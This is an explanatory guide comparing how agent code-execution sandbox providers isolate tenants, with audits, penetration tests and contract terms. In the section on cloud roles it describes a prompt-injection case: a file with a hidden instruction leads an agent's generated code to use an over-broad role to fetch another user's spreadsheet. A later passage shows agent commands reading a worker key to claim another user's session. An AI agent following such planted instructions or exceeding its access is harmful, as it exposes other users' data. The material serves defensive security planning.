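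To get a virtual machine, the customer names a different snapshot, which is the template that Daytona starts the sandbox from. The snapshot `daytona-small` gives a container with one virtual processor, 1 GiB of memory and 3 GiB of disk, and `daytona-vm-small` gives a virtual machine with the same resources. Someone reviewing the customer's code could tell which one it uses only by the `vm` in the snapshot's name.

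A customer who chooses a custom image can also end up with a container. Daytona can build a sandbox directly from a Docker image on request, but only as a container. To get a virtual machine, the customer first has to turn the image into a snapshot of the `LINUX_VM` class and then create the sandbox from it.

Daytona is inconsistent about whether its default sandboxes have their own kernels. In its introduction to sandboxes, it promises each one "a dedicated kernel", then explains that sandboxes are containers by default. On its isolation page, it lists a separate kernel only for virtual machines. A buyer should go by the isolation page, because containers normally share the host's kernel.

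Daytona warns users that `nproc` and `free`, which report processors and memory, show the host's values and not the sandbox's limits. This is another clue to what separates its customers, because in a virtual machine `free` would report the memory given to that machine. On a test server with 64 GiB of memory, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the three microVM products reported only what the sandbox had received, while gVisor and the self-hosted version of Daytona reported the server's total.

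So the default class is very probably not a microVM, but its engine could be runc or something like gVisor. Daytona's *Architecture* mentions Linux namespaces without naming an engine. The self-hosted version uses Docker and runc, and the simplest guess is that the hosted one does too, but Daytona would have to confirm this.

If the guess is right, two customers' default sandboxes on one host send their system calls to the same kernel. Daytona calls its hosts "runners" and says that each one runs several sandboxes and belongs to a shared or dedicated region. Customers can choose between the United States and Europe. Daytona's architecture page doesn't name the company that provides the machines.

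Besides its promise about files and memory, Daytona promises that an API key from one organization can't see or operate on another organization's sandboxes, snapshots or volumes. The control plane enforces this the same way for all four sandbox classes, so moving from containers to virtual machines doesn't change the protection.

### Privileged containers in Daytona's open-source runner

Docker normally restricts what a container can do. Privileged mode lifts most of these restrictions, usually so that the container can manage the host's devices or run Docker itself. Andronchik and Lokhmakov reported in their paper of 24 May 2026 that the open-source version of Daytona's runner starts its sandbox containers in privileged mode. The setting, `Privileged: true`, is in the source code, so a company that installs Daytona on its own servers can't change it in a configuration file.

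The researchers then checked seven layers of protection that an operator might want to add around an engine. With Daytona, an operator could add five of them only by editing its code.

| Layer | What it does | Self-hosted Daytona |
|---|---|---|
| seccomp | Blocks system calls the program doesn't need | Out of reach |
| AppArmor | Limits a program to the files and operations in a profile | Out of reach |
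| User namespaces | Turn the container's administrator into a powerless user on the host | Out of reach |
| no_new_privs | Stops a program from gaining rights by starting another program | Out of reach |
| Process limit | Caps how many processes a sandbox can start | Out of reach |
| Dropped capabilities | Remove parts of the administrator's power | Active for the container's first process, but privileged mode would restore them for later ones |
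| SELinux | An alternative to AppArmor | Not tested, because the server used AppArmor |

Privileged mode accounts for the first four gaps, but the process limit is missing because the runner never passes one to Docker. Without this limit, a program that keeps starting copies of itself could slow down neighbouring sandboxes. Daytona promises that "one sandbox cannot consume the resources of another", but it lists hard limits only for processor, memory and disk. A memory limit would stop some of these programs, though they might slow down other sandboxes first. Andronchik and Lokhmakov estimate that adding a process limit would take one new field and one extra line. Removing privileged mode would be harder because other parts of the runner depend on it.

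All seven layers work with runc when the product around it passes the right settings, so the researchers don't blame runc. They found that an operator of self-hosted E2B could add every missing layer that applied to their server, but they worked this out by reading the code and didn't check that the sandboxes would still run afterwards.

These layers matter much more in a container than in a microVM, where they are a second line of defence behind the virtual machine. Daytona says on its isolation page that code in its containers runs as root, the Linux administrator account, "without affecting the runner". Without user namespaces, root in the container has the same user number as root on the host, and the remaining restrictions have to contain it. Some restrictions still worked in the test. The researchers tried to open 25 hardware devices from inside the container and were denied access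 to 21.

The same study roughly shows how much of the host kernel each engine exposes. The researchers recorded which system calls reached the host while a sandbox ran a trivial command, and again while it ran a short Python data-analysis script.

| Engine | Different calls, trivial command | Different calls, data analysis | Calls the engine's filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker, in E2B | 13 | 13 | 55 |
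| gVisor | 33 | 41 | 84 |
| runc, in Daytona | 57 | 62 | No filter |

Firecracker's count doesn't rise with the harder task because the guest kernel handles the program's calls. In the Daytona container, a different program could use any of the more than 400 calls that the host kernel offers. The gVisor figure of 84 is higher than the roughly 68 that Modal gives for its own service. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested gVisor by itself, and Modal may use another version or configuration.

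Daytona and microsandbox each allowed 11 of the 14 risky operations. But microsandbox uses microVMs, so a kernel exploit there compromises only the guest kernel, not the host's.

All of this concerns the self-hosted version, and Daytona may have changed the code since May. Daytona's isolation page mentions neither privileged mode nor a system call filter. A customer who plans to use the hosted container class can at least ask Daytona whether the hosted runners start sandboxes with `Privileged: true` and, if so, what else limits the code inside.

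### GPU sandboxes never get a virtual machine

Some agents need a graphics processor (GPU), for example to train a small model. None of the three companies offers one inside a virtual machine. Modal supports GPUs only on gVisor, and Daytona's GPU sandboxes are containers. Modal says E2B, Blaxel, Vercel and Cloudflare concentrate on CPUs, but it competes with all four and has an interest in pointing this out.

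A GPU gives the code another route to the host. Programs use the GPU through a driver, and in a container that driver runs in the host's kernel, so a flaw in it might let code escape an otherwise well-restricted sandbox.

Two Daytona sandboxes never use the same GPU at once, but another tenant may get the card afterwards. Daytona doesn't say on its isolation page whether it clears the card's memory in between. The examples in Daytona's *GPU Sandboxes* create ephemeral sandboxes, which Daytona deletes when they stop. Deletion removes leftover files, but not necessarily data on the card.

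Many agents don't need a GPU in the sandbox. The data-analysis company from the earlier example could run the generated Python in a microVM and have its own trusted program call a model on a separate GPU service. The untrusted code would then never interact with the GPU driver.

### Why comparisons put Daytona in different classes

Published comparisons may put a product in the wrong isolation class. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list Daytona as a container product that uses runc, while Modal's article includes it in a list of the best "microVM sandboxes". Daytona's own phrase about a dedicated kernel also suggests virtual machines, although the product uses containers by default.

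Writers cause part of the trouble by reporting an option as if it were the default. "Daytona uses containers" and "Daytona uses virtual machines" are each true of some Daytona sandbox class, but a new customer gets a container by default. The title of Modal's article also fits only some of the seven products it covers. Modal includes itself, although its GPU sandboxes run only on gVisor and gVisor was also its default when it last stated one.

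Articles about these products also go out of date quickly. Daytona's *Sandbox classes and linked sandboxes* presents sandbox classes as new in version 0.183.0, so a comparison written before that release couldn't have described the current choice. Modal's virtual machines went from a restricted test to an ordinary setting between June and the end of September, so an accurate description from July could be wrong by October. MinIO's instructions still use the old experimental switch.

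Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that Daytona uses runc, but they tested only the self-hosted version, so this may not be true of the hosted service. Daytona's isolation and architecture pages don't mention gVisor, so a comparison that says its sandboxes run on gVisor should cite other evidence.

Feature lists cause a subtler mistake by combining the strengths of several sandbox classes, which can lead a buyer to expect a sandbox that no provider sells. Daytona lists its launch time of under 90 milliseconds under the container class, while pausing, forking and a separate kernel belong to its virtual machines. Modal advertises GPUs, memory that grows on demand and full Docker support. According to its documentation, the GPUs and growing memory belong to gVisor sandboxes, and full Docker support belongs to virtual machines.

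The quickest way to check a comparison is to look in the provider's current documentation for the call that creates a sandbox, see which class it gives with no settings, and compare the documentation's date with the comparison's. It also helps to check whether the writer works for a competitor, because competitors have little reason to keep each other's entries up to date. Such an article can still be right, as Modal is when it says that E2B uses Firecracker.

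Northflank, a platform for running whole applications, runs workloads on one of three isolation engines. Emeni (2026) writes in *Northflank vs Modal Sandboxes*, an article on Northflank's own blog, that the company mainly uses Kata Containers with Cloud Hypervisor. Kata Containers is open-source software that starts containers inside a small virtual machine, and Cloud Hypervisor is the monitor that runs the machine. Northflank also uses Firecracker and gVisor "where supported and appropriate". Modal's article mentions only Cloud Hypervisor when it explains microVMs, which is accurate but incomplete. Northflank customers still have to ask which engine their workload gets, especially if it needs a GPU.

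| Provider | Default boundary | Other options | GPU sandboxes | Location of the machines | Claim about other tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker microVM with its own kernel | None on the managed service | None, according to Modal | Google Cloud | Customers never share a kernel, files or memory |
| Modal | gVisor as of September 2026; Modal may change it | Virtual machine, with no test label in the current guide | gVisor only | Customers can pin a region | Continuous automated checks of isolation |
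| Daytona | Linux container; hosted engine not named | Linux or Windows virtual machine, chosen by snapshot | Container, with one sandbox per GPU at a time | United States or Europe | No sandbox can read another's files or memory |
| Northflank | Mainly a microVM, using Kata Containers and Cloud Hypervisor | Firecracker and gVisor in some cases | Offered; ask which engine | Northflank's platform or the customer's cloud account | Describes its sandboxes as secure and isolated |

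## Find out what separates customers on the cloud platforms

Customers can infer even less about isolation from the provider's name at a large cloud than at Modal or Daytona, because Amazon and Google each sell several products that can run an agent's code. These products differ in who decides what separates one sandbox from the next. With managed services, the customer sends code and receives the output, and the cloud provider chooses the engine that runs it. With other products, the customer builds the sandbox from components and can make mistakes in putting them together.

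### Why "container" is a poor clue to the engine

AgentCore Code Interpreter is AWS's managed service for running Python, JavaScript and TypeScript that an agent generates. According to AWS's *Session management*, every session of an AgentCore tool runs in its own microVM. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* describes a "containerized environment", so a buyer who read only that description would put the service in the same class as Daytona's default sandbox.

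Both statements can be true, since the container can run inside the microVM. AWS wrote both pages while AgentCore was in preview and doesn't name the engine in either. LogRocket says it is Firecracker. That is very likely right, because AWS's newer AgentCore documentation mentions a "MicroVM Metadata Service", which is Firecracker's name for that feature.

Cloudflare's product causes the same confusion. InfoQ compared the big platforms in June 2026 and described Cloudflare's sandboxes as container-based, but according to Cloudflare's *Security model*, last updated on 26 August, each sandbox runs in a separate virtual machine. Customers create the sandboxes with a library called the Sandbox SDK, which uses a Cloudflare product called Containers, and that name probably explains the mistake. Cloudflare's account is first-hand and newer, so it is the better source for buyers. However, Cloudflare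 doesn't name the virtual machine monitor on that page.

Vercel is more explicit. Its *Understanding Sandboxes* says that each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM with its own kernel, the same design as E2B's. It also says that the "microVM boundary prevents escapes", which is too strong a claim for any engine. Elsewhere on the page, Vercel says only that it designed the sandboxes to run untrusted code safely. The page also refers readers to a security page that covers hardware side channels, which E2B's promise does not cover.

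Microsoft's Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions uses virtual machines to isolate sessions, despite the word "Container" in its name. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* describes each session as "fully isolated by a Hyper-V boundary". Hyper-V is Microsoft's own software for running virtual machines. Customers can't read its source code as they can Firecracker's, and a flaw in Firecracker doesn't imply one in Hyper-V. Customers who need other software can supply their own container image, and Microsoft promises Hyper-V isolation for those sessions as well in *Azure Container Apps custom container sessions*.

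Microsoft is unusual in saying which attacker it has in mind. Its *Public preview* (2024) offered dynamic sessions for "hostile multi-tenancy scenarios", meaning that some tenants may attack others. When the service left preview in November 2024, Chu (2024) wrote in *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more* that it powers Microsoft Copilot. That gives Microsoft a strong reason to keep the boundary intact, but it doesn't show that the boundary holds.

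Google doesn't name the isolation engine behind its managed service. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Engine Code Execution* promises a "secure, isolated, and managed sandbox environment" and says that the code has no network access and that customers can't install their own libraries. (Google has since renamed the parent product, and Google Cloud's *Code Execution quickstart* calls it Agent Platform.) The service may use gVisor, which Google developed, but Google now uses microVMs in another product, so a buyer would have to ask.

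On its product page, Docker promises "Same microVM boundary on both sides, no downgrade", where the two sides are the customer's laptop and Docker's cloud. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains the boundary carefully, but a note at the top limits that explanation to local sandboxes.

Docker's cloud sandboxes are very probably microVMs, but the evidence is indirect. Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes* mentions saving a "microVM checkpoint", and InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) refers to "hardware-enforced microVM isolation". Docker's instructions don't name the virtual machine monitor. Even if the boundary is identical to the one on a laptop, it has to protect against more in the cloud, because the other sandboxes on Docker's machines may belong to another company rather than to the same person.

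Docker also documents a fault in running several containers in one cloud sandbox. The command `docker exec`, which should run a program inside a particular container, can reach the files of the surrounding virtual machine instead. Docker warns that the command may succeed while reading or writing the wrong files. The microVM still isolates the sandbox, but a customer shouldn't rely on containers inside it to keep two users apart.

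### Which work gets its own boundary

| Product | What gets its own boundary | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Code Interpreter | A session | 15 minutes by default, up to eight hours |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | Whatever the customer starts a microVM for | Up to eight hours |
| Azure dynamic sessions | A session, which the application finds by an identifier | Microsoft manages it |
| Google Code Execution | A sandbox | Keeps its state for up to 14 days |
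| GKE Sandbox | A Pod, Kubernetes' unit for containers that run together | As long as the customer runs the Pod |
| Cloudflare Sandbox SDK | A sandbox, which the application finds by name | No limit given on the security page |
| Vercel Sandbox | A sandbox | Five minutes per session by default, up to 24 hours on the Pro and Enterprise plans |
| Docker cloud sandboxes | A sandbox | One hour by default, extendable to 24 hours from creation |

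On every managed service, one sandbox normally handles many calls, so that a program can use a file it wrote in an earlier call. A customer who wants to isolate each call from the others has to create a new sandbox for each one and delete it afterward.

AWS, Vercel and Cloudflare each use "session" to mean something different. When an AgentCore tool session ends, AWS destroys the microVM and wipes its memory. At Vercel, a session is one run of a longer-lived sandbox. Vercel saves the files when the run stops and restores them for the next, so a sandbox that an agent resumes daily for a week has seven sessions and one set of files. At Cloudflare, several sessions can be open in one sandbox at once, and the same files and processes are visible from all of them.

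If an agent installs a malicious package in an AgentCore interpreter, the package will be gone the next day. In a Vercel sandbox it will still be there unless the customer has turned persistence off, and at Cloudflare it could affect another session within seconds.

The application also has to send each user to the right session. Azure identifies each session by a label in the request. According to Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions overview*, if no session has that label, Azure allocates a new one. A mistake in the label produces no error. An application that labels sessions by company puts all of a company's employees in one session. If the application accepts a label from the user's browser, it may let Bob enter Alice's label and reach her session.

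Cloudflare similarly looks up sandboxes by name. It warns that these names aren't cryptographically secure and tells customers to check who the user is before opening a sandbox. Its example of good code builds the name from the user's ID, while its example of bad code puts every user in the same sandbox, called `shared`.

AWS makes a stronger promise about users, saying in its session documentation that the design "guarantees that one user's tool invocation cannot access data from another user's session". However, AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, which covers a sister service that hosts whole agents, states that "AgentCore does not enforce session-to-user mappings". The customer's own server has to keep track of which session belongs to which user.

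### Managed services and building blocks

AgentCore Runtime is a managed service in which AWS is responsible for the microVM boundary and for patching the operating system's kernel. The customer is still responsible for the agent's code, the permissions and the network settings, and for matching users to sessions. A customer who supplies a container image also has to rebuild it when the software inside needs a patch.

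Lambda MicroVMs leave more to the customer. AWS chooses the engine, Firecracker, but the customer writes the instructions for building the machine and decides when to start one and for whom. AWS describes a MicroVM as an environment for "a single tenant, user session, or job", and the customer chooses which. If the data-analysis company starts one MicroVM per client firm, everyone at that firm shares a kernel and a disk. AWS's promise of no shared kernel between users holds only if the company starts a separate MicroVM for each user.

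A company with five thousand users will be tempted to save money by putting several of them in one MicroVM. InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter who calculated that the smallest setup costs $3.03 a day, more than nine times the price of AWS's cheapest spare container capacity. Suspending idle MicroVMs lowers the bill and still keeps each user in a separate one.

GKE Sandbox lets the customer choose the engine too. It is a feature of Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), which runs a customer's containers on virtual machines, called nodes, that the customer rents from Google. The other Pods on a sandboxed Pod's node therefore usually belong to the same customer. Code that escapes from the sandbox takes over the node and everything else on it, but it is still inside that virtual machine.

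Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* describes two engines. gVisor starts in under 200 milliseconds and supports some GPUs. The other engine is a microVM built with Kata Containers and Cloud Hypervisor, the combination Northflank mainly uses. The microVM takes one or two seconds to start, reserves a quarter of a processor and 130 MiB of memory for each Pod, and doesn't support GPUs. However, it provides a full Linux kernel, which suits agents that need to run Docker.

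To use GKE Sandbox, the customer first enables gVisor on the nodes and then has to request it for each Pod. Google allows Pods that don't request it to run as ordinary containers on the same nodes, which is useful for monitoring tools. So "our cluster has GKE Sandbox" doesn't mean that every Pod running users' code requests gVisor.

The choice of engine also affects protection against side channels. For gVisor, Google uses core scheduling, a Linux feature that controls which programs may use the two threads of a processor core at the same time. Google says this applies only to gVisor Pods. On Intel machines, Google also turns off the second thread by default, though customers on GKE's Standard mode can turn it back on. Unlike E2B customers, GKE customers can see these settings, but they can also misconfigure them.

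### One product name with three possible boundaries

Agent Sandbox is an open-source project that adds sandboxes to Kubernetes. It manages a sandbox's lifecycle, for example by keeping it available over a long task, but relies on the cluster to isolate it. Anyone can install it on their own cluster. Techzine's *Google introduces Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes* describes extra features for GKE, such as starting a sandbox from a saved snapshot.

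Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* shows that one line in a sandbox's configuration determines how it is isolated. If the operator sets `runtimeClassName: gvisor`, the sandbox runs on gVisor. If the line names a Kata class instead, the sandbox gets a virtual machine. If the operator leaves the line out, the sandbox uses the cluster's default engine. On most clusters that is runc, which runs the sandbox as an ordinary container on a shared kernel.

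Three companies could therefore each say that they run agents on Kubernetes Agent Sandbox, yet isolate their tenants in three different ways. InfoQ writes that GKE's version uses gVisor, which is a common setup, but a buyer still has to ask whether a particular cluster uses it.

The project's instructions include a command that lists each Pod with its runtime class, and the expected output is `sandbox-example: gvisor`. The command shows whether the line that sets the runtime class is missing from a Pod's configuration. It doesn't quite prove that gVisor is running, because it prints a name from the configuration, and the cluster's administrator decides which engine that name starts. Customers who buy sandboxes from a company that runs the cluster can't run the command themselves, but they can ask the company for its output and the definition of the runtime class.

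With gVisor or Kata, traffic goes through a router that uses the `X-Sandbox-ID` header to pick the sandbox. The sample request contains that header and no password. This does no harm in the sample, where the request comes from a developer's own machine, but an operator who opens the router to users also has to verify that each user owns the sandbox they name.

### Cloud roles as part of the boundary

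A program on a cloud machine usually gets its permissions from a role, a named set of rights that the customer attaches to the machine. The program fetches temporary credentials from a special local address, so nobody has to store a password. This also helps an attacker whose code is running in a sandbox. AWS warns that any code inside an AgentCore Runtime microVM can fetch the role's credentials from that address.

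Suppose the data-analysis company keeps every user's spreadsheets in one storage area on AWS and gives its sandboxes a role that can read all of it. Alice has a microVM to herself. She uploads a file with a hidden instruction, or asks the agent to list everything it can find, and the generated code uses the role to download Bob's spreadsheet. The code does this without leaving Alice's microVM, and AWS's identity system approves the request because the role's permissions allow it.

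For this company's users, then, the role is the real boundary. The company could give the sandbox no role and have its own server pass in the one file the task needs. If the code must fetch files itself, the role should cover only the current user's folder. AWS recommends that the role have no more rights than the people who can start the agent. Otherwise, an employee who isn't allowed to read the payroll files could ask the agent to read them.

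AWS warns that the permissions its own command-line tool generates for AgentCore are too broad for production, and BeyondTrust's researchers reached stored files through overly broad permissions. For the Code Interpreter, according to AWS's *Resource management*, customers can use a ready-made interpreter with the most restrictive settings or create a custom one with its own role. Switching to a custom interpreter doesn't change the microVM, but the new role may give code access to a company's databases.

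On GKE, a team that moves from gVisor to microVMs for a stronger kernel boundary could expose information about its cluster. Google Cloud says that a Pod on gVisor can't read the cluster's metadata from the node, and can't use other Google Cloud services until the customer grants the Pod's identity a role. The block on metadata doesn't apply to microVM Pods, so the customer has to write a network rule to restore it.

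Other products keep the credentials away from the code. Google's Code Execution has no network access, so the code couldn't use them. Cloudflare lets customers keep a secret in a trusted program that runs outside the sandbox and adds the secret to outgoing requests.

### Who answers when an agent service uses someone else's sandboxes

Model companies now sell agents as a service. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the model and the loop that decides on each action, and the commands run in a sandbox. By default, the sandbox is a cloud container that Anthropic operates, according to Daytona's guide to the service. The security firm Pluto Security examined the service and reports that these containers use gVisor. In this default setup, Anthropic is responsible for the whole system, including the separation between customers.

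Customers can also move the sandbox elsewhere. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains how:

1. The customer creates a session, and Anthropic places it in a queue.
2. A program called a worker, on the customer's side, claims the session.
3. Claude runs at Anthropic and requests a command.
4. The worker runs the command and sends the result back.

Anthropic calls a sandbox "self-hosted" even when the machines belong to another company. It lists guides for E2B, Modal, Daytona, Vercel, Cloudflare, Lambda MicroVMs and GKE Agent Sandbox, among others. The type of isolation depends on the provider. The same Claude agent runs in a Firecracker microVM on E2B, but in a container on Daytona unless the customer picks a virtual machine.

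Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that managed providers "handle the compute and isolation for you". That is true of the boundary between the provider's customers. According to its *Security model*, Anthropic itself promises only to secure the parts it runs, including the queue and the separation of customers there. It doesn't inspect the customer's sandbox image, and it leaves customers to harden the sandbox and set its outbound network rules.

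Which company is at fault depends on where the separation failed. If code escapes from a microVM at E2B and reads another tenant's files, E2B is at fault, and the customer would have to raise it with E2B. If Anthropic's queue delivers Alice's session to another company's worker, Anthropic is at fault. If the customer runs Alice's and Bob's sessions in one sandbox, neither supplier has broken a promise.

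That last mistake is easy to make because Anthropic's introductory example starts a single worker that stays on and runs every command directly on its own machine. This is fine for one developer trying out the service, but a company with many users has to add the separation. The providers' guides do this differently. E2B's *Claude Managed Agents* supplies a template that routes each session to a persistent sandbox. In AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents*, a small program in the customer's account starts a new MicroVM for every session and ends it afterwards.

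The AWS design also shows how a role can undo some of this. The worker needs a key to claim sessions from Anthropic's queue, and the MicroVM's role lets code on the machine read that key. The agent's commands run on the same machine, so unless the customer blocks their access to the role's credentials, a command from Alice's session could read the key and presumably claim Bob's next session. Anthropic tells customers to keep workers' credentials out of reach of the agent's commands. Anyone who adopts AWS's sample should check that its image does this.

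If a customer moves the sandbox, the commands and their results still go to Anthropic, because the model's next step depends on them. Anthropic keeps the session transcripts until the customer deletes them. If the agent prints a spreadsheet to read it, both the sandbox provider and Anthropic then have its contents.

| Provider | Default boundary | Other options | GPU sandboxes | Location of the machines | Claim about other tenants |
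|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter | MicroVM for each session; Firecracker, according to LogRocket | Custom role and network; same microVM | Ask AWS | AWS | One user's tool call cannot access another user's session |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | Firecracker microVM | Customer decides who gets each one | Ask AWS | AWS, in five regions at launch | No shared kernel or resources between users |
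| Azure dynamic sessions | Hyper-V for each session | Customer's own container image, also on Hyper-V | Ask Microsoft | Azure | Full isolation; offered for hostile tenants |
| Google Code Execution | Engine not named | None listed | Ask Google | Google Cloud region the customer picks | Describes the sandbox as secure and isolated |
| GKE Sandbox | Ordinary container until a Pod requests a sandbox | gVisor, or a microVM from Kata Containers and Cloud Hypervisor | gVisor only | Customer's own nodes on Google Cloud | MicroVMs strictly isolate Pods from each other and from the node |
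| Cloudflare Sandbox SDK | Virtual machine for each sandbox; monitor not named | None listed | None, according to Modal | Cloudflare's network | No sandbox can access another's files or processes |
| Vercel Sandbox | Firecracker microVM with its own kernel | None listed | None, according to Modal | Vercel's infrastructure; customers can pick a region | Code cannot see or access processes in other sandboxes |
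| Docker cloud sandboxes | MicroVM; monitor not named | Local sandbox on the customer's machine | None | Docker-managed; owner not named | Same microVM boundary as on a laptop |

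## Read the audit reports, contracts and published code

Buyers often have only the provider's word for which engine it uses. Providers support their claims with audit reports, penetration tests, contracts and sometimes source code. The amount of detail about isolation in these varies a lot, and a SOC 2 report, which most large buyers ask for, may contain nothing about it.

### What a SOC 2 auditor checks

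SOC 2 is the American accounting profession's standard for auditing how a company protects its systems and data. The company describes its system and lists its controls, which are the measures it takes to meet general criteria such as security and confidentiality. An outside auditor gives an opinion. For a Type I report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on one day. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, and records each test and its result.

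The company writes the list of controls, so the auditor might not test the separation between tenants unless the company listed it.

Sandbox providers normally show these reports only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement, but METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has published its own. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the platform on which it runs agents in "secure, sandboxed environments". The controls fill eighteen pages and include background checks, laptop encryption and yearly firewall reviews. None covers the boundary between a sandbox and its host, or between two sandboxes. The closest one divides up METR's network to protect customer data.

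METR is the only user of this platform, so it has no tenants to keep apart, and the lack of a control on the sandbox boundary is not a fault. But it shows that a company can run agents in sandboxes and get a clean audit opinion without any such control. The auditor also excluded the services METR rents from AWS, as is common. METR promises penetration tests of its production environment, but none of the listed controls mentions one.

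A buyer with a sandbox provider's report could check:

- **The system description.** Does it include the sandbox product, and the class of sandbox the buyer will use?
- **The controls.** Does any of them mention tenants, sandboxes or virtual machines?
- **The auditor's test of that control.** Reading a policy is weaker evidence than inspecting the settings on a sample of hosts, and neither is an attempt to break out.
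- **Exceptions**, where the auditor found that a control had failed.
- **The dates and the suppliers left out.**

The description matters because products change more often than they are audited. Modal (2025) announced its first Type II report on 2 January 2025, nineteen days before its sandboxes became generally available and well over a year before it offered virtual machines. Modal provides its latest report on request, and a customer who plans to use the virtual machines should check that the audit covered them.

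Insight Assurance issued Daytona's Type II report on 28 July 2026. According to Daytona's *Trust Center*, the auditor gave a clean opinion for the period from 16 December 2025 to 15 March 2026. Daytona says the areas covered include access control, change management, logging, incident response and vendor management. It doesn't mention isolation there, though the full report may cover it.

On 9 April, less than a month after that period ended, Daytona fixed a flaw that let anyone with command-line access to a sandbox read API credentials from its memory. Daytona told affected customers to replace any credentials they had used before the fix, so the flaw had probably existed during the audited months. An auditor can confirm that a company reviews its code changes, but the reviewers can still miss a bug.

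### E2B's documents, one by one

E2B's security page is a good one to practise on, because E2B explains there how to get each document.

| Document | How to get it | What a buyer can learn about isolation |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | On request, with an NDA | Whether the auditor tested the microVM boundary, and how |
| Bridge letter | Open to anyone | E2B's own word about the months since the audit |
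| Penetration test report | On request, with an NDA | Whether hired testers tried to escape |
| Data processing addendum | On request | E2B's legal duties with personal data |
| Certificate of liability insurance | On request | Nothing, but it bears on whether E2B could pay a claim |
| HIPAA agreement | By email, on Enterprise plans | Who is responsible for health data |
| Subprocessor list | By email | Which other companies handle the data |
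| Completed security questionnaire | By email | E2B's written answers to a buyer's questions |

Unusually, E2B lists "per-sandbox microVM isolation" among the safeguards that an outside auditor tested under SOC 2 Type II. A buyer who signs the NDA can check whether the report includes that control and how the auditor tested it. If the auditor confirmed that E2B's software starts a Firecracker microVM for each sandbox, that would support E2B's description of its design, but it wouldn't show that the microVM is impossible to escape.

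E2B also publishes a list of its controls with their current status, so a buyer can look for isolation before signing anything.

A bridge letter covers the time between the end of one audit period and the next report. The provider normally writes it, not the auditor, so it is the provider's own promise that nothing important has changed. A buyer considering Daytona in December 2026 would be relying on an audit period that ended almost nine months earlier, and could reasonably ask for one.

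Subprocessors are other companies that handle customers' data on the provider's behalf. Their names can show who owns the machines, which Modal's and Daytona's technical documentation doesn't specify. Modal keeps its list in its trust center, and Daytona attaches its list to its data processing agreement. Under Daytona's *Security Exhibit*, customers can object to a new subprocessor, but if they and Daytona can't agree, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract.

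According to AWS's *SOC*, customers can download the company's SOC 2 report from a service called Artifact, and anyone can read a public version called SOC 3. AWS's *Principle 3*, an older page, states that the SOC 2 reports explain how AWS separates customers' environments. AWS launched Lambda MicroVMs only in June 2026, so customers should check that the current report includes that service.

### Penetration tests and bug bounties

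Penetration testers attack the system, so their report can be better evidence about escape than an audit, depending on what the provider hired them to attack. Daytona gives the most detail of the three startups. It says in its exhibit that an independent firm tests it at least once a year, and that the scope includes sandbox isolation and the control plane. Customers can ask for a summary of the results and of what Daytona has fixed. Modal says that it hires outside firms to assess its software security, and E2B says that it commissions independent tests, but neither describes the scope on its security page.

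A buyer could put these questions to any provider:

1. Did the testers try to escape from a sandbox, or to reach another tenant's? Some tests cover only the website and the API.
2. Did they start from an ordinary paid account, as an attacker would?
3. Did they attack the production service? A test copy may have different host settings.
4. Which engine and version did they attack? At Modal, a test of gVisor reveals little about the virtual machines, and Daytona's containers and virtual machines differ just as much.
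5. What did they find, and has the provider fixed it?

If the testers found nothing, it helps to know how many days they spent trying to escape the sandbox, because two days of failed attempts is much weaker evidence of isolation than two months.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Daytona's covers escapes from a sandbox to the host and access from one tenant to another, according to a copy of its *Security Policy* under another GitHub account. Becoming root inside one's own sandbox doesn't count, because Daytona already gives users root access there. Daytona promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

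Daytona's rewards run from $100 to $1,000, which is very little for an escape that might take an expert weeks to find. Microsoft offers $1,250 to $60,000 for flaws in Azure, and Google paid $151,515 for the L1TF Reloaded attack. If nobody has claimed Daytona's reward for an escape, the reason may be that the boundary is strong, or that the people who could break it have better-paid work.

Modal runs a private bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programs. Researchers email Modal for an invitation and can ask in the same email whether sandbox escapes are in scope, since Modal doesn't specify this on its public page. E2B gives an address for reporting flaws but doesn't mention a bounty on its security page.

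### HIPAA agreements and liability limits

Under HIPAA, the American law that protects health information, a hospital that sends patient records to a sandbox provider needs a signed business associate agreement with that provider. The agreement gives the provider legal duties for the records but adds no technical barrier around them.

No American authority certifies companies under HIPAA, as E2B points out, but Daytona's announcement of its trust center refers to "SOC 2 Type I and HIPAA certifications". Daytona now writes of a "HIPAA attestation". A buyer who sees either phrase should ask who issued the certification or attestation and what it covers.

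The agreement may also exclude part of the product. Modal tells customers not to put health information in memory snapshots, in the images that sandboxes start from, or in the older version of its storage volumes. A clinic that signed the agreement could still go against this instruction by saving a snapshot of a sandbox's memory while the sandbox was processing patient records.

If isolation fails, the standard contracts give customers little recourse. E2B's *Terms of Service* (2024) offers the services "as is" and expressly doesn't guarantee that they will be secure. It limits E2B's total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the incident, or $1,000 if the customer paid nothing. Daytona's *Terms of Service* (2025) sets the limit at the last twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. Both companies also exclude liability for indirect losses, such as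 lost profits.

If the data-analysis company from the earlier example spends $400 a month at either provider, it could recover at most $4,800 after a leak, or less than a dollar for each of its 5,000 users.

The customer may even owe the provider money. E2B requires each customer to cover its costs from other people's claims over that customer's use of the service, except to the extent that a claim results "exclusively" from E2B's negligence. If Alice sued E2B over her spreadsheet, and a mistake by the data-analysis company had contributed to the leak, E2B could make the company pay at least part of its costs.

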